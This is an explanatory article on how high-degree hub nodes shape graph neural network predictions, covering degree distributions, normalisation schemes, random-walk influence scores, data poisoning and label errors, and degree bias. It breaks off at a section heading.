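# How high-degree hub nodes shape the predictions of graph-based models, and what follows for label errors and attacks

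## What is a hub, and how do graph-based models use a node's neighbours?

A graph consists of nodes and links that join pairs of nodes. In a social network, the nodes are people and the links are friendships. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and a link joins two papers when one cites the other. Graph-based models classify a node partly from data about the nodes around it. For example, a paper that mostly cites work on genetics is probably about genetics. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (Subramonian, Kang and Sun, 2024) mentions predicting the topic of a document and moderating content as uses of these models.

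In many networks, though, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more links than the rest, so their data are used in many predictions. If a hub has a wrong label, or an attacker alters its data, the error can affect many of those predictions. How much a corrupted hub harms predictions about other nodes is a separate question from how easily someone can change the prediction about the hub itself.

### Degree, hubs and heavy tails

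The degree of a node is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above that of most nodes in the same graph. In *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011) analysed every account active in May 2011, some 721 million people with 68.7 billion friendships between them. The median user had 99 friends and the mean user about 190, while a small minority, the hubs, had many hundreds or thousands, up to the limit of 5,000 that Facebook then imposed. Whether a given degree makes a node a hub depends on the graph. A node with 100 links is a hub where most nodes have two or three, but on Facebook it is close to the median.

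A graph's degree distribution gives the fraction of nodes that have each degree. The distribution is heavy-tailed when that fraction falls more slowly than exponentially as the degree rises, so a few nodes can have a large share of all links. The best-known example is the power law, in which the fraction of nodes with degree k is proportional to k^(−α) for some fixed exponent α.

Suppose α is 2.5 and the smallest degree is 1. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) gives two formulas that show how unevenly the links are then distributed. The fraction of nodes with degree above k is k^(−(α−1)), here k^(−1.5). Each link has one end at each of the two nodes it joins, so a node of degree k has k link ends. The fraction of all link ends that belong to nodes of degree above k is k^(−(α−2)), here k^(−0.5). With k = 100, 0.1% of the nodes have 10% of the link ends, in a graph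 whose mean degree is 3.

The formulas treat degree as a continuous quantity. Summing over whole-number degrees instead gives about 0.05% of nodes a degree above 100, and these nodes hold 7.6% of link ends. This is if anything more extreme, since each of them has on average about 150 times its proportional share. An exponential distribution with the same minimum and the same mean of 3 would give a degree above 100 to about one node in 3 × 10^21. Under the power law, the largest hub also grows with the graph. Newman's estimate of the largest value scales as n^(1/(α−1)) for n nodes, so with α = 2.5, the largest hub in a graph with a thousand times as many nodes has about a hundred times the degree.

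### Why a neighbour is so often a hub

In this example graph, a randomly chosen node has a 0.1% chance of having more than 100 links. The chance rises to 10% for a node at a random end of a randomly chosen link, because k different links lead to a node of degree k. The sociologist Scott Feld described this effect, now called the friendship paradox, in a 1991 paper on why your friends have more friends than you do. Lee and Jo (2026) show in *Friendship paradoxes in networks* that the mean degree of the node at the end of a random link equals the ordinary mean degree plus the variance of the degrees divided by their mean. It therefore exceeds the ordinary mean whenever degrees vary, and by a lot when the distribution has a heavy tail. On Facebook, the ordinary mean was 190 and the mean at the end of a random link was 635.

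A classifier starts from a node and takes in its neighbours, so every neighbourhood counts equally, however many links it contains. This differs slightly from following random links. Lee (2025) showed in *Friendship-paradox paradox* that the gap between the mean degree at the end of a random link and that of a random node's random neighbour depends on the covariance between a node's degree and the mean degree of its neighbours. Without such a correlation, the two means agree and the 10% figure still applies. A node with three neighbours then has a 27% chance that at least one is a hub with more than 100 links, and a node with ten neighbours has a 65% chance. If low-degree nodes gather around hubs, the chance that a random node's random neighbour is a hub rises above 10%. This gathering occurs in a much-studied network of 34 karate club members, where the mean degree is 4.6, the mean at the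 end of a random link is 7.8, and the mean for a random member's random neighbour is 9.6.

Lee also warns that a statement about averages may not hold for most nodes. In a network of 115 American college football teams, both averages exceed the mean degree of 10.66 by less than 0.1, and only 43% of the teams have fewer links than their neighbours do on average. The paradox nearly disappears here because the teams all have roughly the same number of opponents, so the network has no hubs. On Facebook, according to Lee and Jo's review, 93% of users have fewer friends than their friends do on average.

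### The dispute over power laws

Researchers have long disagreed about whether real networks follow power laws, and Broido and Clauset (2019) revived the dispute in *Scale-free networks are rare*. They tested 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, information and social life. Only 4% met their strictest criteria for a power law, and 49% met none of the criteria. A log-normal distribution, which can also have a heavy tail, fitted at least as well in 88% of cases. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) had already replied to the preprint in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*. They thought it unrealistic to expect pure power laws from noisy data, and they used a looser definition from statistics, which allows any shape at low degrees as long as the far tail behaves like a power law. By that definition, 49% of the undirected networks in their collection qualified. However,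 their cut-off, which they admit is arbitrary, allows exponents up to 5. With an exponent of 5 and a minimum degree of 1, only one node in a hundred million would have more than 100 links. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) supported power laws, based on an analysis of how degree distributions change with network size. The measurements are also unreliable. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) ran two fitting rules on 3,440 degree sequences, and in 10.6% of them the rules disagreed on whether the variance of the degrees is finite.

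*Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) describes two camps that use "scale-free" differently, one to describe an ideal network that grows without limit and the other to describe finite data. Holme sides with the view that whether a distribution is heavy-tailed matters far more than whether a power law fits it. That seems right for classifiers, because the effects of hubs on predictions require only a heavy tail. Facebook's degree distribution bends visibly away from a power law, but a random friendship there still leads to someone with 635 friends on average.

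### Classifying nodes from a few labels

The usual task is node classification, in the form that *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) made standard. The model is given the whole graph and a list of features for every node. In a citation network, where each node is a paper, the features record which words occur in the paper. The model is given the correct class for only a few nodes (20 per class in Kipf and Welling's citation network experiments) and must predict the class of the rest.

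Their graph convolutional network (GCN) is a kind of graph neural network (GNN), a neural network that computes each node's representation by combining the node's own features with those of its neighbours. One layer computes, for each node i,

hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ cᵢⱼ W hⱼ ),

where hⱼ is the current list of numbers for node j, and the sum runs over the neighbours of i and, in the GCN, over i itself. W is a matrix that training adjusts and that all nodes share. The function σ is a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers by zero. Each term cᵢⱼ W hⱼ is the message from j to i, hence the name message passing, and the number cᵢⱼ sets how much that neighbour counts.

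A two-layer GNN does this twice. By the second layer, each neighbour's representation already includes the features of its own neighbours, so the prediction for a node depends on every node within two links of it. A final step turns the result into a probability for each class. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce errors on the labelled nodes only, but the computation also uses the features of unlabelled nodes.

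Using a node's neighbours makes predictions much more accurate. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), the two-layer GCN reached 80% accuracy, while an ordinary two-layer network that ignores the links reached 56%.

### How much each neighbour counts

Most of what a hub can do to other nodes depends on cᵢⱼ. Write dᵢ for the degree of the receiving node and dⱼ for the degree of the sender. Mean normalisation sets

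cᵢⱼ = 1/dᵢ,

so the layer takes a plain average over the neighbours. Symmetric normalisation, the choice in the GCN, sets

cᵢⱼ = 1/√(dᵢdⱼ),

and the sender's degree now matters as well. (The GCN first gives every node a link to itself, which raises all degrees by one; the numbers here leave that out.) Take a node with four neighbours, one of them a hub with 100 links and another an ordinary node with 4. Mean normalisation gives both a weight of 0.25. Symmetric normalisation gives the ordinary neighbour 0.25 and the hub 0.05, a fifth as much. Each receiver hears less from the hub, but the hub still has a hundred receivers.

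Kipf and Welling derived this formula from a general theory of filtering signals on graphs, not from concern about corrupted hubs. They kept only the simplest filter, which mixes a node with its direct neighbours, and the square roots come from the standard normalised matrix used in the theory. They did consider uneven degrees, however. An earlier model had learned a separate weight matrix for each degree, which becomes unworkable when degrees vary widely, and normalisation let them use one matrix per layer for all nodes.

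A third option is to let the model learn the weights. In the graph attention network of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, a small network computes a score for each link from the features at its two ends:

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( aᵀ[W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ] ).

Here a is a learned list of numbers, ‖ joins two lists end to end, and LeakyReLU is a function that shrinks negative numbers. The weight is then

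cᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ),

with k running over the neighbours of i and i itself, so that the weights around each node add up to one. If all the scores are equal, this is a plain average again. The degree of the sender appears nowhere in the formula, and a hub gets a high or a low weight according to its features and those of the receiver.

### Label propagation and homophily

Some classifiers have no neural layers. Label propagation, which Kipf and Welling credit to Zhu and colleagues in 2003, uses no features either. It fixes the scores of the labelled nodes, 1 for their own class and 0 for the others, and then looks for the scores of the remaining nodes that make the squared differences across links as small as possible in total. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

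fᵢ = (1/dᵢ) Σⱼ fⱼ

for every unlabelled node i, with the sum over its neighbours: each score is the average of the scores around it. In practice one can simply repeat the averaging until the numbers stop changing. There is another way to read the result. Start at an unlabelled node and keep stepping to a random neighbour until you hit a labelled node; the score for a class is the probability that the labelled node belongs to it. The averaging weights are those of mean normalisation, with no discount for hubs, and random walks pass through hubs often.

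These methods work best when linked nodes tend to share a class, which is called homophily. A common measure of homophily is the share of a graph's links that join nodes of the same class or, for a single node, the share of its neighbours that belong to its class. Label propagation relies entirely on homophily. Kipf and Welling thought this assumption too restrictive, since a link may carry information other than similarity, so they designed the GCN to work without forcing linked nodes towards the same answer. Averaging over neighbours still makes linked nodes more alike. Homophily can vary a lot within one graph. For example, a specialist paper may cite only its own field, while a statistics handbook may be cited by papers from many fields.

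### Errors, attacks and the benchmark graphs

A corrupted node is one whose label, features or links are wrong, either by accident or because of an attack. A target node is one whose prediction an attacker wants to change. The two can be the same node, but often are not. For example, an attacker who wants a minor paper misclassified might alter the text of a famous survey that it cites, making the survey the corrupted node and the minor paper the target. If the attacker wants the survey misclassified instead, the target is a hub, which GNNs usually classify more accurately than other nodes.

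Poisoning corrupts the data before the model is trained, while evasion corrupts the input of a model that is already trained. In the usual benchmark set-up, a model trains on the same graph whose nodes it later classifies, so the same false link can count as either. It is poisoning if the experimenters retrain the model on the altered graph, and evasion if they keep the old matrices and recompute the predictions. Label noise, meaning wrong labels among the training nodes, can harm a standard GNN only through training, because a trained GNN takes only features and links as input. Label propagation has no separate training stage, so a wrong label directly affects the scores.

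Most experiments on these questions use three small citation graphs. The nodes are papers, the classes are their topics, and the models treat citations as undirected links. Veličković and colleagues used the same versions as Kipf and Welling, with 20 labelled papers per class for training, 500 papers for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Mean degree | Classes | Features per node | Labelled training nodes |
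|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 | 7 | 1,433 | 140 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 | 6 | 3,703 | 120 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 | 3 | 500 | 60 |

Labels are scarce in Cora. If its 140 labelled papers were scattered at random, a paper with four links would have about a one-in-five chance of having a labelled neighbour, which is one reason to use a second layer.

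Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, plotted the degrees in all three graphs and found that most papers have few links, while a small number have many more. They called this a power law based on the plots, but given the dispute above, "heavy-tailed" is a safer description. The graphs are also small, so an experiment on their hubs may involve only a handful of nodes. In a graph of Cora's size, the power law with exponent 2.5 would put only one or two papers above 100 links.

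## How much does a hub influence the predictions for other nodes?

A graph-based model uses a hub's features in the computation for every node linked to it. Their total effect depends on the hub's weight at each of those nodes and on how many there are. Even when normalisation reduces that weight, the hub can still have far more total influence than an ordinary node.

### From features to a random walk

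One way to measure the influence of node u on node v is to change one feature of u by a tiny amount and record the change in each output of v. The ratio of the two changes is a derivative. In a GCN for Cora, with 1,433 features per paper and seven classes, every pair of papers has 10,031 such derivatives, and the table that holds them is the Jacobian matrix. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the influence of u on v as the sum of the absolute values in this table. Adding these sums over every node v, including u itself, gives the influence score of u.

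In one layer, a small change δ in the features of u changes the sum that v computes before the non-linear step σ by cᵥᵤWδ. Here σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so it passes the change on wherever the sum is positive and blocks it elsewhere.

With two layers, the features of u can reach v through any node t linked to both, or through the self-loops, by staying at u or at v for one layer. Each path contributes the product of its two weights, cᵥₜcₜᵤ. Under mean normalisation this is 1/dᵥ × 1/dₜ, where degrees count the self-loop as one link, as in all the formulas below. This product is also the probability that a walker who starts at v and picks one of the available links at random at every step, the self-loop included, goes first to t and then to u. Adding up all the paths gives the probability that a two-step walk from v ends at u. The walk runs backwards, from the node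 that receives the information to the node that supplies it.

Let M be the matrix with entry Mᵥᵤ = 1/dᵥ wherever v and u are linked or identical, and zero elsewhere. The probability that an L-step walk from v ends at u is then the entry (M^L)ᵥᵤ. Xu and colleagues proved that, for an L-layer network with mean normalisation,

expected Jacobian of v with respect to u = ρ · (M^L)ᵥᵤ · W_L ⋯ W₁,

where ρ is the probability that ReLU leaves a path open. The weight matrices and ρ are the same for all pairs of nodes, so the influence score of u is proportional to

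Σᵥ (M^L)ᵥᵤ,

the sum of column u of the walk matrix. Every row of M^L adds up to one, so the column sums average one across the graph. A node with a score of 1 has exactly average influence.

The proof assumes that every path is open with the same probability. In a real network, whether ReLU lets a change through depends on the features at each node, so this probability may differ between paths that link papers on the same topic and paths that link papers on different topics. Without ReLU, the result doesn't need this assumption, because the layers multiply out to M^L times the features times one combined weight matrix. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) derives the same result for layers that sum their inputs, with the unnormalised link matrix in place of M.

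Xu and colleagues also checked the theorem on trained GCNs. They compared heat maps of how strongly the surrounding nodes influence a chosen node with heat maps of the random walk from that node, and the two looked much alike. The influences on each receiving node are rescaled to add up to one, so the maps are good evidence about where a node's information comes from. They cannot show whether the outputs of different nodes are equally sensitive overall, which is an assumption behind the column sum.

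The column sum also predicts changes in the model's loss, which measures how far its class scores are from the correct answers. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) shows this for the same small disturbance added to the features of any single node. Under Xu's assumption and a further one about how labels are distributed, the expected change in total loss is the node's column sum times a constant. The column sum resembles PageRank, which also ranks nodes by where random walks end up. Some attacks use the column sum to choose which nodes to alter, but Ma and colleagues found that this raised the loss by a large margin without significantly raising the share of wrong predictions.

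### A star with one hub and 99 leaves

The simplest graph with a hub is a star. In this example, the hub links to 99 leaves, which have no other links. With self-loops, the hub has degree 100 and each leaf has degree 2. The scores below are calculated by hand from the formulas.

| Normalisation | Layers | Hub's weight in one leaf's output | Hub's score | A leaf's score | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
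| Mean | 1 | 0.50 | 49.5 | 0.51 | 97 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.255 | 25.7 | 0.75 | 34 |
| Mean | very many | 0.336 | 33.6 | 0.67 | 50 |
| Symmetric | 1 | 0.071 | 7.0 | 0.57 | 12 |
| Symmetric | 2 | 0.036 | 4.1 | 0.78 | 5.2 |
| Symmetric | very many | 0.047 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| None (plain sum) | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 50 |

In a star graph with one hub and 99 leaves, a one-layer model with mean normalisation averages each leaf's features with the hub's. The hub therefore has a weight of 1/2 in each of the 99 leaf outputs and 1/100 in its own, for a total of 49.51. Each leaf has a weight of 1/2 in its own output and 1/100 in the hub's, for a total of 0.51. The totals for all 100 nodes add up to 100, so the hub has about half of all the influence in the graph.

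With symmetric normalisation, the hub has a weight of 1/√(2 × 100), or 0.071, in each leaf's output. Adding its weights in all 99 leaves' outputs and the 0.01 in its own gives a total of 7.0. A leaf has a weight of 0.5 in its own output and 0.071 in the hub's, for a total of 0.57.

With a plain sum, every weight is 1. The hub's features enter 100 outputs and a leaf's features enter two. Each leaf combines its own features and the hub's in equal parts, as under mean normalisation. The ratio of the hub's score to a leaf's is 50 instead of 97, because a leaf's features enter the hub's output with a weight of 1 instead of 1/100.

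Only mean normalisation makes the scores add up to the number of nodes. The total is 63.5 for one symmetric layer and 298 for one unnormalised layer. The hub-to-leaf ratio is the fairer comparison, since training can rescale all the outputs together by changing W.

Adding a second layer under mean normalisation roughly halves the hub's score, to 25.7. A walker who starts on a leaf can be at the hub after two steps by staying and then moving (probability 1/4) or by moving and then staying (1/200). These sum to 0.255, so the 99 leaves contribute 25.2. The hub itself adds 0.495, the probability that a walker who starts there is there again after two steps.

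In the remaining 49% of cases, a walker from one leaf ends on another leaf. So in a two-layer network, a leaf's output takes 25.5% from its own features, 25.5% from the hub's and 49% from the other 98 leaves', which can reach it only through the hub. The hub shapes predictions even where its own features do not matter, because it determines which nodes' features mix. Xu and colleagues saw this as a drawback for nodes attached to a hub, because those nodes' own features count for little after a few layers. They proposed a network that can use the output of every layer, and on a citation graph it learned to let such nodes rely mostly on themselves.

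With more layers, the hub's score goes to 37.4, then 31.7, and settles at 33.6. In the long run, a random walk on a connected graph with self-loops spends time at each node in proportion to that node's degree, wherever the walk started. The hub has 100 of the 298 link ends (counting each self-loop once), so in the limit each of the 100 walks ends there with probability 0.336. In general, a node's score settles at its degree divided by the mean degree, here 100/2.98.

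In real graphs, some nodes approach the limit much faster than others. Xu and colleagues followed random walks in a Google+ social network. A walk from the dense core covered almost the whole network within a few steps. One from the sparse fringe stayed among a few nodes until about the fifth step, when it reached the core and spread quickly. After two or three layers, a hub in the core therefore affects other core members but not some people at the edge.

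### Weight at one neighbour and total reach

In the star, the hub's weight in a single neighbour's output is different from its influence score, which is the sum of those weights over all the nodes it reaches. Under mean normalisation, the weight at a neighbour does not depend on the hub's degree, but under symmetric normalisation it shrinks as that degree grows. The influence score grows with the hub's degree in both cases, as long as the hub's neighbours are similar to those of other nodes.

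An exact formula is available for any depth. A walk from v to u and the reverse walk from u to v use the same links, and their probabilities differ only because one includes the factor 1/dᵥ and the other 1/dᵤ. Hence dᵥ(M^L)ᵥᵤ = dᵤ(M^L)ᵤᵥ, and summing over v gives, for mean normalisation,

score of u = dᵤ × (average of 1/d over the nodes where an L-step walk from u ends).

The same argument for symmetric normalisation gives

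score of u = √dᵤ × (average of 1/√d over the same nodes).

In the star with one layer, a walk from the hub almost always ends at a leaf. The formulas give 100 × 0.495 = 49.5 for mean normalisation and 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 for symmetric normalisation, as before. If the hub had 199 leaves instead of 99, its score would double under mean normalisation, because its weight at each leaf would stay at 0.5. Under symmetric normalisation, its weight at each leaf would fall by 29%, from 0.071 to 0.05, so its score would rise by 42%.

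A high degree does not guarantee high influence, because the averages in these formulas also matter. With one symmetric layer, a node with ten links, all to hubs of degree 100, scores 0.39, while a node with four links, all to leaves, scores 1.46. Mean normalisation widens the gap to 0.19 against 2.2. A link to a large hub adds little influence because the hub averages over many other nodes, whereas a neighbour with few links has few other inputs to dilute the message.

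This distinction explains why two papers appear to contradict each other. In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) derived the Jacobian for a GCN without ReLU and concluded that high-degree nodes affect their neighbours less than low-degree nodes do, so they designed attacks that use low-degree nodes. Tang and colleagues, whose theorem comes next, concluded that influence increases with degree. Both can be right, because Hussain and colleagues measured the effect on one neighbour, while Tang and colleagues added up effects over many nodes.

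Even the discount per neighbour depends on depth, however. In the formula of Hussain and colleagues, the factor 1/√(dᵥdᵤ) multiplies a sum over all paths between the two nodes. They read the effect of degree off the factor alone, but the sum changes with degree too. With two layers, for linked nodes, it is

1/dᵤ + 1/dᵥ + Σₜ 1/dₜ,

where t runs over the neighbours that u and v share. A hub may well share more neighbours with v than an ordinary node does, which offsets part of the discount. With very many layers, the weight of u in the output of v becomes proportional to √dᵤ. A hub of degree 100 has a fifth of the weight of a neighbour of degree 4 after one layer, but five times the weight in the limit. The GCNs in common use are much closer to the first case, since two layers tend to work best on citation graphs.

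Xu and colleagues remarked that symmetric normalisation gives nearly the same walk probabilities as mean normalisation, especially when the two nodes have similar degrees. But the difference is large between a hub and a low-degree node. Under symmetric normalisation, the influence of u on v equals the walk probability times √(dᵥ/dᵤ), for any number of layers. For the hub's influence on a leaf in the star, this factor is 0.14, so the hub has about a seventh of the weight it would have under mean normalisation.

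Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers on why GNNs classify high-degree nodes more accurately, and five of them gave as a reason that hubs gain influence as a network gets deeper. In the star, the hub's influence instead falls between one layer and two, and its limit is also lower than its starting point. The node with ten links to hubs does gain influence with depth, from 0.19 to 2.2 in a graph with a mean degree of 5. Depth therefore raises the influence of a node with well-connected neighbours and lowers that of a hub surrounded by leaves.

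### The theorem that influence grows with the square root of degree

The best-known result on hubs and influence is Tang and colleagues' theorem that, in an untrained GCN with ReLU and symmetric normalisation, a higher-degree node always has a higher influence score than a lower-degree one. Their score sums influence over the labelled nodes only, because they wanted to know which nodes matter most in training.

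The proof starts from the derivative between nodes i and k and separates out the step at i, which has dᵢ neighbours. It assumes that neighbours are randomly distributed, and so replaces the total weight of the walks from each neighbour to k with one constant, ν. The sum over neighbours is then dᵢν, and multiplying it by the normalisation factor √dₖ/√dᵢ gives ν√(dᵢdₖ), so the influence of i grows with √dᵢ.

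The constant is the weakest part of the theorem's proof. In a two-layer GCN, a node has no influence on nodes more than two links away, so the walk weight is exactly zero for most pairs of nodes in a sparse graph. In Cora, where labels are scarce, a well-cited paper with no labelled paper within two links scores zero by Tang's definition, while a rarely cited paper that cites a labelled one has a positive score. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every pair of nodes, though it may hold on average.

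With symmetric normalisation, the exact formula for the influence of node u is √dᵤ times the average of 1/√d over the nodes where walks from u end. The theorem has a constant in place of that average. Influence therefore grows as the square root of degree if hubs and ordinary nodes have similar surroundings, faster if low-degree nodes gather around hubs, and more slowly if hubs link mostly to other hubs. The star is an example of faster growth. Its hub has 50 times the degree of a leaf, so the theorem would predict an influence ratio of 7.1, but with one layer the ratio is 12.

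Tang and colleagues describe their quantity as the influence of node i on node k, but they differentiate the output of i with respect to the features of k, which measures the influence of k on i. Under symmetric normalisation the two are equal, because the weight of a path is the same in both directions. Under mean normalisation they differ. Every node's output is then an average, so the hub and each leaf receive a total influence of 1, but the hub exerts a total influence of 49.5 and each leaf 0.51. Applying the definition as written to a network with mean normalisation would therefore suggest that degree makes no difference.

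The theorem also concerns a network before training. Tang and colleagues computed influence scores on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and a large graph of Reddit posts, and the score rose with degree on all four. Training could still change the pattern, since it determines which features pass through ReLU at which nodes. A different measure, conviction, gives some sign that training affects the role of degree. It is meant to identify the nodes that a trained network relies on. *A Bochner Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians* (2026) applies it to a GNN whose links carry their own learned matrices. The rank correlation between conviction and degree was 0.07 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.33 afterwards. However, conviction is not the influence score, and it correlated weakly and negatively (−0.18) with the gradient of the loss with respect to a node's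 features, which is more similar to Tang's score.

*RawlsGCN* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the gradient used to update a GCN's weight matrix is a sum over nodes, with each node's contribution weighted by the sum of its normalised link weights. This holds exactly at every training step. Under symmetric normalisation, the weight equals the one-layer influence score, so in the star it would be 7.0 for the hub and 0.57 for a leaf. A hub's large weight does not guarantee a large effect on the gradient, however, because the weight multiplies the node's current representation combined with the average error signal from its neighbours. If a hub's neighbours belong to many classes, those signals may largely cancel.

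### What attention changes

In a graph attention network, the weights on each node's incoming links sum to one, as under mean normalisation, but the model learns the weights. Xu and colleagues noted that their theorem still holds if the walker chooses links with these learned probabilities instead of equal ones. The influence score is still a column sum, but the matrix now depends on the features.

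The hub's score in an attention network can vary widely. With uniform attention in the star, it is 49.5. If the hub's raw attention score at each leaf is 2 higher than the leaf's own, the hub gets a weight of 0.88 at each leaf and a total score of about 87. If its raw score is 2 lower, the weight is 0.12 and the total about 12. The symmetric GCN, whose weights don't depend on the hub's features, gave a score of 7.0. An attention network can give the hub a lower score than that, but its formula doesn't require it.

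The formula also tends to treat a hub similarly at every node it is linked to. The raw score of a link is LeakyReLU(pᵥ + qᵤ), where pᵥ depends only on the receiving node's features and qᵤ only on the sender's. LeakyReLU is increasing, so the ranking of senders by raw score is the same at every receiving node. A hub with a very high q outranks the other neighbours at nearly all the nodes it is linked to, even where it is irrelevant. A typical attention network runs several of these scoring functions in parallel, and each can produce a different ranking, which weakens the effect.

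The random-walk picture also leaves out part of the hub's influence here, because it treats the weights as fixed. Changing a hub's features changes its q, which changes the hub's weight at all its neighbours. Under mean or symmetric normalisation, the features don't affect the weights.

### Influence in trained models

Later researchers have used the Jacobian mostly to study distance. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to compute how many links away, on average, a model's information comes from. A review, *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025), lists a version by Di Giovanni and colleagues that removes the effect of degree. The best evidence on hubs in trained models comes from experiments that remove nodes.

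Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence*, measured a node's influence by deleting it and its links, rerunning an already trained GNN, and adding up the changes in the predicted class probabilities of all the other nodes. Doing this for every node took up to 41 hours, so they looked for faster approximations. One uses only the degrees of the nodes around the deleted one and a few adjustable constants. For node classification with a GCN, its estimates correlated with the measured influence at 0.87 on Cora, 0.83 on Citeseer, 0.93 on PubMed and 0.95 on a citation graph of 169,343 papers. For three other kinds of GNN, including attention networks, the correlations on the same graphs were between 0.81 and 0.96.

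With its constants set for mean normalisation, this approximation is almost the same as the one-layer influence score. When a neighbour of degree d loses one link, mean normalisation raises the weight of each remaining link from 1/d to 1/(d−1), and the change added up over the neighbour's d links is 1/(d−1). The approximation sums this quantity over all neighbours of the deleted node, while the influence score sums 1/d. So the hand-calculated score for the star is a good guide to how much a trained model's predictions change when a node is deleted, at least on citation graphs. On two graphs of Twitter users, with directed links of five types, the correlations were only 0.63 and 0.76.

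Li and colleagues kept the trained model fixed. If a hub's data are wrong before training, the errors also affect the weight matrices, and through them the predictions for nodes far beyond the hub's reach. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) separates the effect of adding or deleting links through message passing from the effect through changed parameters. The two effects were similar in size but only weakly correlated. A score that captures only message passing may therefore miss about half of the damage from poisoning, and what it captures gives little indication of the rest.

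Degree is a much poorer guide to how a node influences other predictions through training. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) estimated how much each labelled node helps a simplified GCN, then removed 5%, 10% or 15% of the training nodes in order of that estimate and retrained a full GCN. Accuracy on all three citation graphs fell much further than when nodes were removed by degree or at random. With 15% removed, the gap exceeded 20%.

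Antonelli and Bojchevski (2025) made the most thorough measurements in *Node-Level Data Valuation on Graphs*, using more than 2,500 hours of computing. They repeatedly trained GNNs on random subsets of a graph's nodes and recorded each node's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus that of the highest-scoring wrong class. They then fitted a linear model to predict the margin based on which nodes were present. Its coefficients show how much each node's presence helps or hurts the prediction for any other node.

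On Cora ML, a variant of the Cora graph, a small group of nodes had most of the influence, and most were training nodes. A few unlabelled nodes mattered more than many training nodes, often because they had many links to training nodes of their own class. Nodes mostly helped predictions in their own class and hurt those in other classes. Degree was important among nodes with a strong positive influence, but less so among those with a strong negative one. Antonelli and Bojchevski also tested node rankings on six graphs by deleting up to 500 nodes from the top of each ranking. Accuracy fell most steeply with the rankings from the two best valuation methods, which consistently beat degree, used only as a simple baseline.

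These results seem to conflict with the high correlations Li and colleagues reported, but the experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and counted every change in a prediction, whether for better or worse. Antonelli and Bojchevski retrained the model and tracked whether predictions became more or less correct, so labels and classes mattered. The random-walk score has no sign and does not use labels. It estimates well how far a change to a hub's features spreads through a trained model, but whether that change makes the predictions worse also depends on the hub's class, its neighbours' classes and whether the hub is a training node.

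## Do hubs themselves get better predictions?

On most graphs tested, GNNs classify high-degree nodes more accurately than low-degree ones, a difference called degree bias. Tang and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and a graph of Reddit posts, and among nodes with few links the error rate fell sharply as degree rose. They also found that hubs are much more likely to have a labelled neighbour. If Cora's labelled papers were scattered at random, a paper with 2 links would have a 10% chance of a labelled neighbour, and a paper with 100 links would have a 99.5% chance.

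The bias persists in newer models. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, tested twelve methods, including several large models pretrained on many graphs. For each method, they measured the gap between its accuracy on the 20% of test nodes with the highest degrees and its accuracy on the 20% with the lowest. On the four graphs for which they plotted all twelve methods, most methods did better on the high-degree nodes, but the gap varied a lot. For the pretrained model GFT, it was 14.58 percentage points on a graph of Wikipedia articles and 3.62 on a graph of products. No method had the smallest gap on more than one of the four graphs.

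However, the top fifth is a much broader group than the hubs. In the power-law example with exponent 2.5, it includes nodes with only about three links. These gaps therefore show that a few more links help, but they provide little evidence about nodes with hundreds.

### A bound on the chance of error

Subramonian and colleagues tried to explain the bias with a bound on the probability of misclassifying a node. They keep the graph and the classes fixed and treat each node's features as a random draw from a distribution that belongs to its class. For a node of class c and some wrong class c′, the margin is the model's score for c minus its score for c′. The model prefers the wrong class when the margin is negative. If the average margin is positive, then

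P(model prefers c′ to c) ≤ 1/(1 + R), where R = (mean margin)² / (variance of the margin).

This is Cantelli's inequality, a standard limit on how often a random quantity falls far to one side of its mean. It holds for any classifier, even one that ignores the links. If the mean margin is three standard deviations, R is 9 and the error probability is at most 10%. The bound is loose, since for a normally distributed margin the probability would be 0.13%.

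The links enter when the classifier is a GNN. Subramonian and colleagues analyse a simplified one, without ReLU, that adds up a term for the node's own features, a term for the average over its neighbours, a term for two-step walks and so on, each with its own weight matrix. For mean normalisation and L layers they prove that

R ≥ (β₀ + β₁ + … + β_L)² / ( M (L+1) (α₀ + α₁ + … + α_L) ).

β_l is the average margin that the features contribute at the nodes where an l-step random walk from the starting node ends. It is large when those nodes belong to the same class as the starting node, or when many of them are training nodes, because the model tends to classify training nodes correctly by a wide margin. M is a cap on how much a single node's contribution can vary. The collision probability α_l is the chance that two separate l-step walks from the same starting node end at the same place. If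 the walks end at many different nodes, α_l is small and the model averages over many independent draws, so their noise largely cancels.

### Degree 2 against degree 100

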